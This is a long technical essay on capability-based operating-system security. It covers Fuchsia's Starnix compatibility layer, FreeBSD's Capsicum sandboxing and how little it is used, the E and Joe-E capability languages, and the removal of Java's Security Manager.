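Most Fuchsia software comes in components, which are packages of code that declare the capabilities they use and the ones they offer to others. The system connects components by following routes that the surrounding components declare. A component that fetches web pages, for example, receives the network services routed to it and can't reach an unrelated service just by knowing its name. Zircon has no equivalent of KeyKOS's checkpoints, so handles disappear when the machine restarts. The component framework then uses the declarations to give each program its starting handles again.

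Fuchsia's security overview says that the system "aims to have no ambient authority". It falls short of that aim because a handful of calls are open to every program and Google made compromises for Linux software.

### POSIX Lite and Starnix

The first compromise was POSIX Lite, a library that provides part of the standard interface on top of Fuchsia's own. When a program calls write(), the library turns the call into a message and sends it through the channel behind the file descriptor. The developers left out anything that implied mutable global state, their term for information that programs across the system can refer to and change. This ruled out kill(), so anyone porting a program that used it had to edit the source code to call zx_task_kill() and arrange for the program to receive the right handle.

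Fuchsia's *RFC-0082*, a design proposal that the project accepted in March 2021, says this had worked well because Google had the source code of everything it needed to run. Google now wanted to run software that it couldn't recompile, and Android apps were the main example. Many contain native code compiled in advance for Linux, and Google couldn't edit the kill() calls in that code.

One option was to run the whole Linux kernel in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. This would have taken little work, since Linux already implements the system calls its programs need. But Linux would have managed its own files and scheduled its own programs, so Linux software would have integrated poorly with the rest of Fuchsia. The developers planned to offer a virtual machine, but they also designed Starnix, a Fuchsia component that carries out Linux system calls itself.

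Starnix restores the parts of Unix that POSIX Lite left out. It gives each Linux process a number, a user identity and a group identity, and keeps a table that matches the numbers to Zircon handles. It also presents a directory from its own namespace, such as /data/root, to all its Linux programs as the root of a single file tree. Linux processes that share one instance of Starnix form a container.

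Fuchsia's developers chose to copy even Linux's quirks, because existing programs might depend on any of them. They ran into a problem that KeyNIX had faced thirty years earlier. On Linux, the kernel can interrupt a program and make it run its own signal-handling code, but in 2021 Fuchsia had no mechanism for that.

The original proposal for Starnix put it in a separate process from the Linux programs, but warned that the simplest ways of passing calls between them would be too slow. According to Fuchsia's description of Starnix system calls, Google later divided the memory of each Linux process in half. The Linux program occupies the lower half, and the upper half contains starnix_kernel, which all processes in the container share. While Linux code is running, Zircon keeps the thread in restricted mode, where it can reach only the lower half.

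With the table from the 2021 design and this later mechanism, a Linux program ends another one as follows.

1. The program calls kill() with a process number and the signal that ends a process.
2. Zircon sees that the thread is in restricted mode. It doesn't handle the call, and passes control to starnix_kernel in the upper half of memory.
3. Starnix reads the registers that Zircon saved, recognises the call and looks up the process number in the container's table.
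4. Starnix compares the user identities of the two processes to decide whether the caller may end the other one.
5. If so, Starnix calls zx_task_kill() with its own handle to the target.

The last step fully complies with Zircon's rules, because Starnix holds a capability to the target process. The Linux program, which has no such capability, gave only a process number, and Starnix acted on its behalf after checking the program's identity. Starnix is therefore in the same position as the compiler in Hardy's story, a deputy with broad authority that has to work out, on every request, what the caller is allowed to do.

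### What protection is left inside a container, and between containers

Within a container, Linux programs have roughly the protection that Linux gives them, so Ann's game can again end her editor. The 2021 proposal predicted that Starnix would rarely need its access checks at first, and that the checks would grow more complicated as Google found more uses for Starnix.

Fuchsia's January 2026 release notes list a large amount of work on enforcing SELinux, the system of extra access rules that Android uses on Linux. The rules covered files, debugging, and messages between Android processes, among other things. Another change prevented unauthorised access to a process's memory after the process switched to running a different program. The July 2026 notes list fixes for bugs in Starnix's handling of user and group identities that allowed local privilege escalation, in which a program already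 on the machine gains authority it shouldn't have.

The Zircon kernel has no user identities, so it can't contain bugs in checking them. Starnix had to recreate them to run Linux software, which introduced a kind of bug that Linux systems have always had to guard against. This supports Ts'o's prediction about compatibility layers.

Protection between containers is stronger. Each has its own process table and file tree, so a process ID in one container can't refer to a process in another. A program that exploited a bug in starnix_kernel could take over everything in its container and use any handle the container held. But it would have no handle to the rest of the device, and to go further it would need a bug in Zircon or in a service the container was allowed to contact. The proposal suggested running two Linux programs in separate containers whenever they needed strong isolation, and said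 this should use fewer resources than two virtual machines.

How much this helps depends on what goes into each container. Putting every Android app in a single container protects Fuchsia from the apps, but Linux's rules still govern the apps inside it. Giving each app its own container would isolate them well, but apps that expected to share files or signal one another would stop working unless somebody built a way to do so across containers. Shapiro told Ts'o he couldn't avoid this choice between isolation and compatibility, and in Fuchsia it arises for each container.

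### Compatibility now means more than POSIX

Compatibility layers have to imitate more than they did in 1999. *POSIX Has Become Outdated* (Atlidakis, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) examined 1.1 million free Android apps and more than 71,000 packages for Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Android implemented 821 POSIX functions. No app's native code linked to 114 of them, and 1% of apps or fewer linked to each of another 364.

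The researchers also used 45 popular Android apps by hand while recording their calls. One function, ioctl(), accounted for only 0.6% of the calls but more than 16% of their total processor time. It is a catch-all for commands that POSIX doesn't define, and the apps used it mostly for graphics and for Binder, Android's own system for messages between processes. The study covered consumer software, so it is weak evidence about servers, where POSIX may matter more.

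A layer that implemented POSIX perfectly would therefore fail to run a typical Android app, and Google has had to reproduce much more. The 2026 release notes list work in Starnix on Binder, a graphics interface for Qualcomm chips, Linux's newer methods of input and output, and small programs that applications can load into the Linux kernel. One developer built KeyNIX in six months, while Starnix was still gaining basic Linux features five years after Google approved its design. The comparison is rough because KeyNIX was far less complete, but running other people's software clearly takes more work than it used to.

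Speed depends on the file system as well as on the translation of system calls. The Starnix proposal cites the first Windows Subsystem for Linux as a warning. That system ran Linux programs by imitating the Linux interface on Windows, and its performance suffered because the Windows file system behaved differently from what Linux programs expected. Microsoft replaced it with a version that ran a real Linux kernel in a virtual machine. Starnix could have the same problem if Fuchsia's file system were slower than the one Linux uses.

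Capability systems can therefore run existing programs, but this gets harder the more those programs rely on the old platform. The programs also keep most of their ambient authority, which removes much of the reason for switching.

### Where Google used Fuchsia

Fuchsia first reached customers in 2021 on the Nest Hub, a smart display. The Verge reported that Google had begun replacing Cast OS on the device through an update that would take several months to reach everyone. Most owners were unlikely to notice the change. The device suited Fuchsia because Google supplied its software and could recompile it, so POSIX Lite was enough and Google did not have to wait for Starnix. Google later moved the other models in the series to Fuchsia.

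On these displays, Fuchsia reaches the fourth level of the adoption scale, where ordinary software runs with only the capabilities it is given. A Linux program running in Starnix would be an exception. Fuchsia reaches this level on only a narrow range of products.

Fuchsia's expansion beyond the displays went badly. In January 2023 Google laid off about 6% of its workforce, but 9to5Google's *Google's Fuchsia and Area 120 see significant cuts in layoffs* reported that at least 16% of the roughly 400 people working on Fuchsia were laid off. Later that year the team marked all its smart speaker hardware, including the chips in the Nest Mini and Nest Audio, as unsupported and deleted the code for it. OSnews, citing 9to5Google, reported that the team gave no reason. One chip, apparently meant for a tablet dock, didn't meet Fuchsia's processor requirements, and its manufacturer had tried and failed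 to work around that.

In 2024 Google began work on "microfuchsia", a version of Fuchsia that runs inside virtual machines. The journalist Mishaal Rahman, quoted by OSnews, suggested that it might replace the cut-down Android that phones use for certain protected tasks. Fuchsia is easier to adopt in a virtual machine than on a whole phone, because existing apps can stay on Android outside it.

Google is still actively developing Fuchsia. It published releases in January, April and July 2026, and much of the work in them concerned Android and Linux software. On 20 October 2026 it began sending a Fuchsia-based update to all three Nest Hub models (Schoon, 2026, *Google rolling out minor Nest Hub update*). But the hardware is ageing, and a week earlier Schoon had asked why Google hadn't released a new model in five years (2026, *Hey Google, where is the next Nest Hub?*).

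Google's larger investment went into Linux, as its new laptops, called Googlebooks, show. The company had been using one version of the Linux kernel for Chromebooks and another for Android phones. In *You Have Every Reason to Distrust Googlebooks*, Barr (2026) interviewed Michael Wendling, a director of product management at Google, and reported that the company chose the Android version for Googlebooks. Sharing a kernel lets Google develop the laptop system and Android together and update both on the same schedule. The laptops also offer programmers a Linux terminal, which runs in a virtual machine.

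### Technical causes and unexplained decisions

Google's engineers documented the compatibility problem themselves. They wanted to run Android's native code, which POSIX Lite couldn't do, so they built a large component that brings back user identities and process numbers. This is good evidence that existing software made it difficult to take Fuchsia from displays to phones and laptops. The chip that fell short of Fuchsia's requirements was a second technical obstacle, but it affected one device and was unrelated to POSIX.

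The case for a technical cause is much weaker for the layoffs and the speakers. Google never said why it cut the Fuchsia team more deeply than the company as a whole. It could have recompiled the software for its own speakers, as it did for its displays, so a lack of Unix compatibility is an unlikely reason for dropping them. Google may also have lost interest in smart speakers for reasons unrelated to operating systems. OSnews suggested in 2024 that managers considered Android and ChromeOS good enough and saw too little return in replacing them, but it called this speculation.

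The laptops fall somewhere in between. A product built around Android apps has good reason to use the kernel those apps already run on, and the benefit of shared development fits the compatibility explanation well. But Wendling was comparing Android's kernel with the one in Chromebooks. Barr's account doesn't mention Fuchsia, and Google hasn't said whether it ever considered Fuchsia for the laptops.

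## The cost of adapting existing programs: Capsicum in FreeBSD

Google replaced Unix in Fuchsia and then had to build Starnix to run Linux programs. Capsicum instead adds capabilities to FreeBSD, a free Unix system, and leaves the old interface in place. Existing programs therefore keep working, but each needs changes to its source code before it runs under capability rules. Watson and colleagues, at Cambridge and Google, designed Capsicum to keep those changes small. Some programs needed only a few new lines, yet most FreeBSD software still doesn't use Capsicum.

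### How a program gives up its authority

A program adapted to Capsicum starts as an ordinary Unix program and gives up most of its authority partway through.

1. It opens the files, devices and network connections it will need, by name, using the user's authority.
2. It narrows the resulting file descriptors. Capsicum divides what a descriptor allows into about 60 rights, such as reading, writing or changing the file's permission settings. A program can remove rights from a descriptor but can't add them back.
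3. It opens channels to any helper services it will need later.
4. It calls cap_enter(), which puts the process into capability mode. The process can never leave this mode, and any process it starts inherits the restriction.
5. It does its risky work, such as reading data from strangers, with only the descriptors it holds.

In capability mode, the kernel blocks or restricts requests that identify a resource by a system-wide name. Watson and colleagues listed eleven sets of such names in FreeBSD, including file paths, process numbers, network addresses, shared memory segments and system clocks. One interface for reading and changing system settings has about 3,000 entries, and they left roughly 30 available. A forbidden request returns an error and the program keeps running.

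A program that can't know in advance which files it will need can hold a descriptor for a directory and open files beneath it by relative path. With a descriptor for /lib, for example, a program can open libc.so.7 but not ../etc/passwd. The original design rejected every path containing "..", even harmless ones, because two restricted processes could otherwise have worked together to escape by rearranging directories while the kernel was checking a path.

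Looking up the network address for a name such as freebsd.org is harder to prepare for, because the program has to read a configuration file and contact a server. FreeBSD's Casper services do this kind of work outside the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the program runs. *Sandbox Your Program Using FreeBSD's Capsicum* (Freeland, 2025) shows how to limit a program's channel to a Casper service so that it can look up only freebsd.org, on one port and with one version of the internet protocol. Without such limits, a program that needs one of a service's functions gets access to all of them.

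### Adapting tcpdump and gzip

The tcpdump utility captures network traffic and prints it as text. Its code for interpreting packets has a long history of security bugs, and anyone on the network can send it malformed data. But its structure suits Capsicum, because it opens the capture device at the start and then reads and prints packets in a loop. Watson and colleagues added a call to cap_enter() just before the loop, which took two lines including the error message.

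They then listed the descriptors the process still held and found that it had full access to the user's terminal, including key presses. Six more lines of code stopped it from reading the terminal but still let it print.

A trace of tcpdump's system calls revealed another problem. Tcpdump normally shows the names of computers instead of their numeric addresses, and it uses the standard C library to look them up. The library doesn't try to open /etc/resolv.conf or contact a name server until the first lookup. By then tcpdump was already in capability mode, so both attempts failed. The fix was to switch to a different lookup library, which passes each query to a separate program on the same machine.

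The version of tcpdump that FreeBSD shipped had a simpler workaround. At first, it entered capability mode only if the user turned off name lookup, according to Watson and colleagues' later list of adapted programs. Casper's name service later removed this condition.

Gzip, a compression tool, required far more work. It opens files as it works through the names on its command line, so the Capsicum version splits it into two processes. One opens the files and passes pairs of descriptors to the other, which compresses the data in a sandbox. The split added 409 lines, about 16% of the program, mostly to pack and unpack messages between the two processes.

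"Capsicum: Practical Capabilities for UNIX" describes a mistake made while adapting gzip to run its compression code in a sandboxed process. The adapted version was unexpectedly faster than the original because it didn't pass the user's chosen compression level to the sandboxed process, which therefore used the wrong setting. The compiler couldn't detect the mistake because the variable for the compression level existed in both processes.

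### Sandboxing Chromium, and the cost in speed

Google's Chromium browser allowed a more direct comparison because it already used several sandboxing mechanisms on different operating systems. Watson and colleagues added Capsicum and counted the lines of code each mechanism needed.

| Mechanism | System | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Access control lists | Windows | 22,350 |
| Seccomp (2010 version) | Linux | 11,301 |
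| Chroot, which limits a process to one directory tree | Linux | 605 |
| Seatbelt, Apple's policy system | Mac OS X | 560 |
| SELinux | Linux | 200 |
| Capsicum | FreeBSD | 100 |

Capsicum's sandbox was also stricter than most of the others. The chroot version left the network open, and the SELinux policy let the sandbox read every file in /etc. But "Capsicum: Practical Capabilities for UNIX" acknowledges that 100 lines were enough only because Chromium's developers had already moved the code that displays web pages into separate processes and arranged for them to receive fonts and other files as descriptors. The seccomp figure is out of date. In 2010 seccomp allowed a process almost nothing except reading and writing, so Chromium needed elaborate code to get around it.

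Speed was not a serious obstacle. Capsicum programs still make direct system calls, whereas KeyKOS and EROS relied on messages between processes. On a 1.86 GHz Xeon processor, using a restricted descriptor added about 0.06 microseconds to each call, or 10% for the fastest call in the test. Tcpdump showed no measurable slowdown. Splitting a program added more overhead. Each run of the sandboxed gzip took about 2.4 milliseconds longer than the unsandboxed version, though with files of around 512 kilobytes their running times were within 5% of each other.

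### Who uses Capsicum

Capsicum was an experimental option in FreeBSD 9.0 and has been part of the standard kernel since 10.0, and the current manual still describes it. A list by Watson and colleagues, from around versions 10 and 11, names 13 converted programs supplied with the system. Many of them handle network or storage traffic. For example, the program that receives audit logs from other machines can add to files in one directory but can't alter the records already there. In a 2017 talk, *Case studies of sandboxing base system with Capsicum*, Zaborski described further conversions, including bspatch, which applies software patches.

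Neither source gives a total to compare these programs with. The closest figures come from *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2024). They searched the source code of packages, the additional programs that users can install, and found that 43 of FreeBSD's 30,763 packages (0.14%) called Capsicum directly. On a fresh installation, 3 of the 47 running processes used Capsicum. About 45% of packages depended in some way on a sandboxed package, but the sandboxed package might do only a small part of a program's work.

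Capsicum didn't spread far beyond FreeBSD. David Drysdale ported it to Linux at Google in 2013, but ten years later Alhindi and Hallett found no package using it in Debian or Fedora, two major Linux distributions.

Chromium seems not to have kept its Capsicum support. The Cambridge Computer Laboratory distributed the modified browser from a separate repository. In March 2026, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *FreeBSD Capsicum vs. Linux Seccomp Process Sandboxing* wrote that the changes had never entered FreeBSD's official package collection, and that no browser in the collection ran in a sandbox. The comment is weak evidence, and Alhindi and Hallett counted three FreeBSD browser packages with Capsicum calls. Both claims could be right if the packages contain the code but FreeBSD builds them without it.

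CloudABI, which Ed Schouten started in 2015, made capability mode compulsory. Schouten (2017) explained in *Whats Going on With CloudABI* that a Capsicum program runs its start-up code with full authority, while a CloudABI program is in the sandbox from its first instruction. Whoever starts the program lists its files and network connections in a configuration file. A launcher then opens them and passes the descriptors to the program.

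CloudABI also left out the library functions that couldn't work in a sandbox. A programmer porting existing software therefore got a compiler error wherever the code needed changing, instead of a failure at run time. With LevelDB, a database library, the errors pointed to the one component that handled files, and Schouten changed it to use a directory descriptor. Volunteers helped him port the Python interpreter and Bitcoin's server software.

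FreeBSD 11 included support for CloudABI, but Linux users had to install a custom kernel or use an emulator. Nuxi, which hosted the project on GitHub, eventually announced that CloudABI "never got enough traction to be sustainable" and recommended WASI, a later interface that CloudABI had inspired. In September 2021, *Drop cloudabi* (kib, 2021) proposed removing CloudABI from FreeBSD, and a reviewer agreed that there was "no value and ongoing cost to keep it".

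CloudABI made it much easier to find the code that needed changing, but still attracted few users. It was a small project and also required a new way of building and starting programs, so its failure doesn't show which obstacle mattered most.

### Seccomp, pledge and containers

Other ways of restricting programs have spread further, and they generally let developers leave a program's structure alone.

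| Mechanism | What the developer does | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | Opens resources in advance, splits the program or uses Casper | Whatever the remaining descriptors and services allow |
| Seccomp filters (Linux) | Lists the system calls the program may make | Any resource that the permitted calls can reach |
| Pledge and unveil (OpenBSD) | Names broad groups of operations, and the file paths the program may use | Everything in the chosen groups and paths |
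| Containers | Packages the program with its own set of files, often without editing its code | Everything in the container |

Seccomp filters can check numbers passed to a system call but not text, because the call contains only the memory address of the text. So a filter can allow or forbid opening files, but it can't allow one path and forbid another. The program also keeps its ambient authority for every call the filter allows.

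Pledge groups system calls into "promises". The most common promise, stdio, covers 69 calls that almost every program needs. Unveil limits which paths a program can use, but the developer must choose them carefully. Alhindi and Hallett found that arping, a network tool, uses unveil to allow the entire file system. Arping's seccomp version allows only nine system calls, while its FreeBSD version has no sandbox.

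Capsicum doesn't always lead to the strictest sandboxing. The server gmid sometimes has to run other programs to produce a page. Under Capsicum and seccomp, those programs would inherit the server's restrictions and might not work, so the developer moved this job to a separate process and left that process unsandboxed. Pledge's restrictions don't pass to new programs in the same way, so on OpenBSD the developer could sandbox both processes.

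Containers require the least work from programmers, but they protect the rest of the machine from a program without protecting one part of the program from another. If tcpdump ran in a container, a malicious packet could still take over everything tcpdump could reach there.

Alhindi and Hallett found direct use of seccomp in 0.68% of Debian's packages and 0.62% of Fedora's, while 1.48% of OpenBSD's packages used pledge or unveil. These figures are rough, partly because different versions of the same program count separately (Debian had 97 packages of Firefox alone). The contrast was much greater among the processes running after start-up, where OpenBSD had sandboxed 33 of 36. OpenBSD's developers maintain those programs themselves and decided to restrict nearly all of them. Most developers of outside packages didn't even use pledge, one of the simplest mechanisms.

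### Where the retrofit cost lies

The number of lines is a poor measure of the effort of adapting a program to Capsicum. In gmid, the sandboxing code took 28 lines for Capsicum, 96 for pledge and unveil, and 549 for seccomp, yet Capsicum is the least used of the three. Omar Polo, who wrote gmid, described Capsicum in *gmid sandbox* as probably the easiest to understand but the least flexible.

Much of the work is finding hidden dependencies like the one in tcpdump. Zaborski warned FreeBSD developers that "libc is not your friend", meaning that ordinary C library functions may open files without the programmer noticing. The function that gives the local time reads time zone data, for example, and functions that report errors may load translated messages. FreeBSD now has helper functions that load both in advance. *Security Sandboxing Using ktrace(1)*, Freeland's 2023 status report, notes that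 searching source code for forbidden operations is tedious and requires a developer to know everything that capability mode forbids. Freeland's extension to FreeBSD's tracing tool records these violations automatically, but only in the parts of a program that run during the trace.

Some programs had to be restructured before Capsicum could sandbox them. Gzip needed two processes, and Solar Designer (2012), in *Using FreeBSD Capsicum for program and library sandboxing*, reported that Ben Laurie, one of Capsicum's designers, took 13 separate steps to sandbox bzip2, a similar tool. Anderson, another of the designers, wrote in *Towards Oblivious Sandboxing* that existing methods needed "invasive modifications" and proposed starting unmodified programs inside compartments instead. Programs that needed few changes either already had a convenient structure, like tcpdump, or had been split up earlier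 by their developers, like Chromium. FreeBSD's dhclient, which obtains a computer's network address, needed only about two lines of changes because OpenBSD's developers had already divided it into privileged and unprivileged parts.

A usability trial in *Playing in the Sandbox* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2025) suggests that developers avoid restructuring their programs when they can. Seven programmers with seccomp experience had an hour to sandbox a 115-line program that checked a server and kept a log. None of them rearranged it to open its files and connections first, which would have allowed a stricter filter. One had about half an hour left but said, "I don't want to modify my entire program". Seccomp let them keep the program's structure, while Capsicum would have required them to rearrange it or use helper services.

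The trial also shows why testing takes time. The programmers whose filters worked ran the program between 8 and 30 times. One gave ChatGPT a trace of the program's system calls and asked it to write the filter. The trace ended before the program first tried to rename its log file, so the program failed at that point, a few rounds into its loop. Anyone writing a filter from that trace alone would have left the same gap. Two of the six working filters, including ChatGPT's, omitted a call that the program needed to exit after an error. ChatGPT's filter and one written by hand also allowed many calls used only during start-up, including one that could start new programs.

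Zaborski had similar trouble in FreeBSD itself, where it was hard to test every path through a program. Dhclient crashed in capability mode because it starts before the system's logging service. Changing the start-up order wasn't practical, so the developers wrote a new Casper service for logging.

There is less evidence on maintenance. In the trial, several programmers chose not to restrict the details of system calls because a later change to the program could break the filter. One gave the example of a server moving to a newer version of the internet protocol. FreeBSD's version of sshd, the remote login server, did fail in capability mode, because a patch specific to FreeBSD opened a configuration file. None of these studies measured how much work it takes to maintain a sandbox over several years, and Alhindi and Hallett stress that their results from seven people don't generalise.

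Watson and colleagues had anticipated much of this in 2010, when they called programmability the largest problem with Capsicum and similar approaches. Dividing a program into processes that exchange messages makes it harder to write, debug and maintain, and developers also have to work out which divisions would improve security.

The Hacker News commenter who wrote about Chromium said Capsicum saw limited use because FreeBSD lacked the decades of work that OpenBSD had put into separating privileges. This largely restates the retrofit explanation, since separating privileges is the part of adapting a program that takes the most effort. It is also consistent with the small changes that dhclient and Chromium needed.

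The effort of adapting existing programs doesn't fully explain Capsicum's limited adoption, however. Seccomp took almost twenty times as much code as Capsicum in gmid, yet the share of Linux packages that use seccomp is larger than the share of FreeBSD packages that use Capsicum, perhaps because Linux has many more users to protect. Zaborski also thought Capsicum was not hard to use in new code. If adapting old programs were the only obstacle, new FreeBSD programs should use Capsicum routinely, but Alhindi and Hallett's survey doesn't show whether they do because it didn't separate new programs from old ones.

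## Capability languages: E and Joe-E

Capsicum had to work with existing programs. E and Joe-E are programming languages meant for new code, so they help show what obstacles remain when nobody has to adapt an old program. They also divide authority more finely than Capsicum, where all the code in a process shares the same descriptors. A capability language can give different authority to two small pieces of one program.

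### Turning objects into capabilities

In an object-oriented language such as Java, a program consists of objects that combine data with the procedures, called methods, that work on it. One object can use another only if it holds a reference to it, so a reference is already close to a capability. In *Robust Composition*, the doctoral thesis that describes E, Miller (2006) argues that turning references into capabilities only requires removing a few abilities that object-oriented programming never depended on.

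In a capability language, programs must not be able to make references out of data. C++ allows this because a programmer can turn any integer into a memory address and use whatever is stored there. Java prevents it through memory safety, which stops a program from reading or writing memory outside the objects it may use. A Java program can get a reference only by creating an object or receiving a copy of an existing reference.

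A capability language must also have no global state that programs can change. A static variable in Java belongs to a class, not an object, so two pieces of code with no references to each other can use it to exchange data, or even capabilities.

Finally, libraries must not grant authority by themselves. Any Java code can call `new File("/home/ann/letter.txt")` and get an object that lets it read, overwrite or delete the letter. Like Unix's `open()`, the constructor takes a string and returns authority over the file it names.

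When all three conditions hold, an object can have a reference to another only if it had the reference when the program started, it created the other object, its creator supplied the reference, or a third object that could reach both passed it on. A reviewer can therefore follow the references from a piece of code to find the most that code could affect.

### A payment between two programs

*Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) shows how this helps, using the example of a currency for an online game. The design has two short classes, Currency and Purse. Whoever holds a Currency object can create money. A Purse object holds a balance, and its takeFrom method moves money into it from another purse.

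Suppose Ann has 100 coins and wants to buy a sword from Ben for 10. Neither trusts the other's code.

1. Ann's code creates an empty purse in the same currency and moves 10 coins into it from her main purse.
2. It passes the new purse to Ben's code. Ben's code never receives a reference to the main purse, so it can't touch the other 90 coins.
3. Ben's code calls takeFrom on Ben's own purse, with Ann's new purse as the source. The method checks that both purses use the same Currency object, that the amount isn't negative and that the source contains at least 10 coins. If a check fails, no money moves.
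4. If the call succeeds, Ben has the coins and his code hands over the sword.

Ann can't pay with a fake purse that reports a false balance, because no one can write variants of the Purse class. Neither player can create coins without the Currency object. A reviewer can confirm this by reading only the two classes. In ordinary Java, the reviewer would have to read the entire program, because a feature called reflection lets code anywhere change an object's private data.

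The purses don't stop Ben from taking the coins and keeping the sword. To prevent that, Ann and Ben would need a third object they both trust to hold the coins and the sword until it has received both.

### E and references between machines

E began at Electric Communities, which built EC Habitats, a graphical virtual world that ran across many people's computers. Its developers first made Original-E, which added features for concurrent programming to a capability-secure subset of Java. They wanted users to extend the world with their own code but withheld that feature until they could offer it securely, and the company failed before they could. The board had already released E as open source when the company's business plans changed, and Miller and others continued to develop it.

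E groups objects into vats. A vat resembles a process, with its own memory, a single thread and a queue of incoming messages. Objects in the same vat call each other directly and wait for the answer, as in Java. To reach an object in another vat, a program uses an eventual send, written `<-`, which adds a message to the other vat's queue and returns immediately. The sender gets a promise, a reference that stands for the result until it exists.

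Each vat finishes one message before it starts the next, so no other code can change the vat's objects while it is handling a message. Vats also never stop to wait for each other. This rules out conventional deadlock, in which two programs each wait for something the other has locked. Miller notes that E programs can still get stuck in other ways.

A program can send messages to a promise before the result arrives. For example, a program in New York can request a file from a directory in Tokyo and immediately request the promised file's size. Both messages travel to Tokyo together, which saves a round trip. If the connection fails, the promise breaks and the program can handle the failure.

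References between machines rely on cryptography. Each vat has a public and a private key, and a fingerprint of the public key identifies the vat. Suppose an object in vat A can reach both Ben's object in vat B and a printer in vat C, and needs to let Ben's object print.

1. Vat C chose a long random number for the printer when it first shared it. Vat A already knows this number.
2. Vat A sends vat B the number, the fingerprint of vat C, and a list of network addresses where vat C might be.
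3. Vat B contacts those addresses and checks that whoever answers has the private key that matches the fingerprint.
4. Vat B then reveals the number over an encrypted connection, and vat C delivers Ben's messages to the printer.

An impostor can't pose as vat C without its private key, and a stranger can't print without guessing the number. An attacker who takes over vat B can misuse every reference held by any object there, but no others. Capabilities still offer less protection between machines than inside one, because a reference, which can never become data inside a vat, travels between vats as data that a dishonest machine can pass on by any route.

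### CapDesk and the DARPA browser

Marc Stiegler used E to write CapDesk, a desktop on which applications start with very little authority. When a user double-clicks a file, drags it or picks it in an open-file window, CapDesk gives the application a capability to that file. Users grant access through actions they would perform anyway, without answering separate permission prompts.

A related system, Polaris, did something similar for existing Windows programs by running each one in its own user account. This protected the user's other files from Excel, for example, but every part of Excel still had all of Excel's authority. In his thesis, Miller describes CapDesk and Polaris as one system for the sake of explanation, but says that nobody had yet integrated them.

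Stiegler also led development of the DarpaBrowser, a web browser that could safely use a potentially malicious plug-in to draw pages. Miller called it a proof of concept and not yet a practical browser. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a security review, which David Wagner and E. Dean Tribble completed in 2002. According to Miller, they found many vulnerabilities.

Some of the problems the reviewers found came from E's use of Java's libraries. E's developers had chosen which library methods E programs could call, a process known as taming. Mettler and colleagues report that the reviewers found the developers had accidentally allowed a number of methods that broke capability rules. Such mistakes can undo the language's guarantees even if the language itself has no flaws. Tribble had worked with Miller on E, so the review wasn't fully independent, but that hardly makes its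 criticisms less credible.

### What Joe-E removes from Java

Wagner later designed Joe-E with Adrian Mettler at the University of California, Berkeley. They thought programmers were reluctant to switch languages because of their experience with the old one and the code they had already written in it. So Joe-E only restricts Java and adds no new syntax. Every Joe-E program is a Java program with the same meaning, and ordinary Java compilers and debuggers work on it.

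A tool called the verifier enforces the rules. It is a plug-in for Eclipse, a popular program for writing Java, and marks violations much as a compiler marks errors.

| What the verifier rejects | Why |
|---|---|
| `new File("name")` | It turns a string into authority over a file |
| `getParentFile()` | It lets the holder of one file climb up to the whole disk |
| Static fields that can change or lead to changeable data | They let unconnected pieces of code share data and capabilities |
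| Defining native methods, which run code written in other languages | They can do anything, including breaking memory safety |
| Exceptions (error reports) that contain changeable objects | They could carry a capability past code that meant to keep it private |
| `finally` blocks, and handlers for severe errors | They could use an object left half-updated when, for example, an attacker makes the program run out of memory |

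Joe-E code that needs a file has to receive a File object from whoever starts the program or from another part of the program. Java programmers already do something similar, called dependency injection, to make their code easier to test.

Mettler and colleagues tamed Java's libraries method by method, and some methods were hard to classify. One constructor for File objects could let a program open any file, although it looks like ordinary attenuation. It takes a directory and the name of a file inside it, deriving access to the file from access to the directory. But if the directory is null, Java's value for "no object", Java treats the name as a path from the top of the disk. Joe-E blocks this constructor and provides a substitute that first checks that the directory is not null.

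The researchers checked each method before allowing it, a process called taming, and left out any they were unsure about. They still thought they might have allowed something dangerous, and called the difficulty of taming "a substantial weakness in our approach".

### The two Joe-E case studies

The researchers adapted an open-source library for reading HTML, originally more than 10,000 lines of Java, so that it always gave the same result for the same input and couldn't affect anything else. The other application, Waterken, is a server that runs web applications from parties who distrust each other in a single Java process. Waterken has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of ordinary Java.

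Waterken saves an application's data after every message and relies on Joe-E's rules to find every change. If Waterken missed a change to one purse in the game, a player could spend the same coins twice. Joe-E prevents applications from keeping changeable data in static variables, which Waterken might not check.

These case studies show that Joe-E can support programs of moderate size. They measured how much code the researchers wrote, but not how long the code took to write, how fast it ran, or how many security bugs Joe-E's restrictions prevented. The researchers reported no serious trouble with the restrictions, but they knew the language better than anyone, and they expected most other programmers to need training in capability design.

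### Why a subset of Java loses most of its libraries

Joe-E keeps Java's syntax and tools, but much of Java's value comes from its libraries. The researchers described the part of the libraries they had tamed as small but enough for useful programs. They expected only a relatively small fraction of the classes in a typical version of Java's standard library to pass the verifier unmodified.

Libraries from other developers have the same problem. A library might open its own configuration file or keep a cache in a static variable, and either would break Joe-E's rules. To use such a library, a Joe-E developer can review its methods and add the safe ones to the taming database, rewrite it in Joe-E, or wrap it in ordinary Java. With a wrapper, somebody has to review both the wrapper and the library as carefully as any other trusted code, since ordinary Java can break Joe-E's guarantees.

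Combining the languages the other way round is much easier. An ordinary Java program can use Joe-E for its plug-ins, such as decoders for unfamiliar image formats, without changing the rest of its code. This protects the program from the plug-ins, but the program itself keeps all its ambient authority, much like the Linux programs in Fuchsia's containers.

An earlier project, the J-Kernel, tried to keep existing Java libraries usable by enforcing capability rules only between groups of classes and leaving the code inside each group alone. According to Miller, it stopped working when Java 1.2 changed the rules for loading classes. Joe-E avoided this risk by checking source code and leaving Java's class loading unchanged.

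### The end of Java's Security Manager

Java's own maintainers also tried to limit what code could do, using the Security Manager. It was part of Java from the first release, when browsers ran small downloaded programs called applets. A separate policy assigned permissions to each body of code, so the Security Manager wasn't a capability system. When a program tried to open a file, the library called the Security Manager, which checked the permissions of all the code in the chain of calls that led to the request.

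*JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021) proposed preparing the Security Manager for removal, and Java 17 began warning people who used it. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley) permanently disabled it in Java 24. A non-functional version of its interface remained for old libraries, with removal planned for later.

The work of maintaining the libraries was a major reason. Java 1.0 had only eight core packages, so it was feasible to add checks wherever they were needed. By Java 24, more than 1,000 methods had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own permissions. For example, if a program with no permission to read files requested the local time, the library had to use its own stronger permission to read the time zone database. The same hidden dependency troubled programmers using Capsicum. The maintainers had to consider such cases in every new library feature and every change to the affected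 methods.

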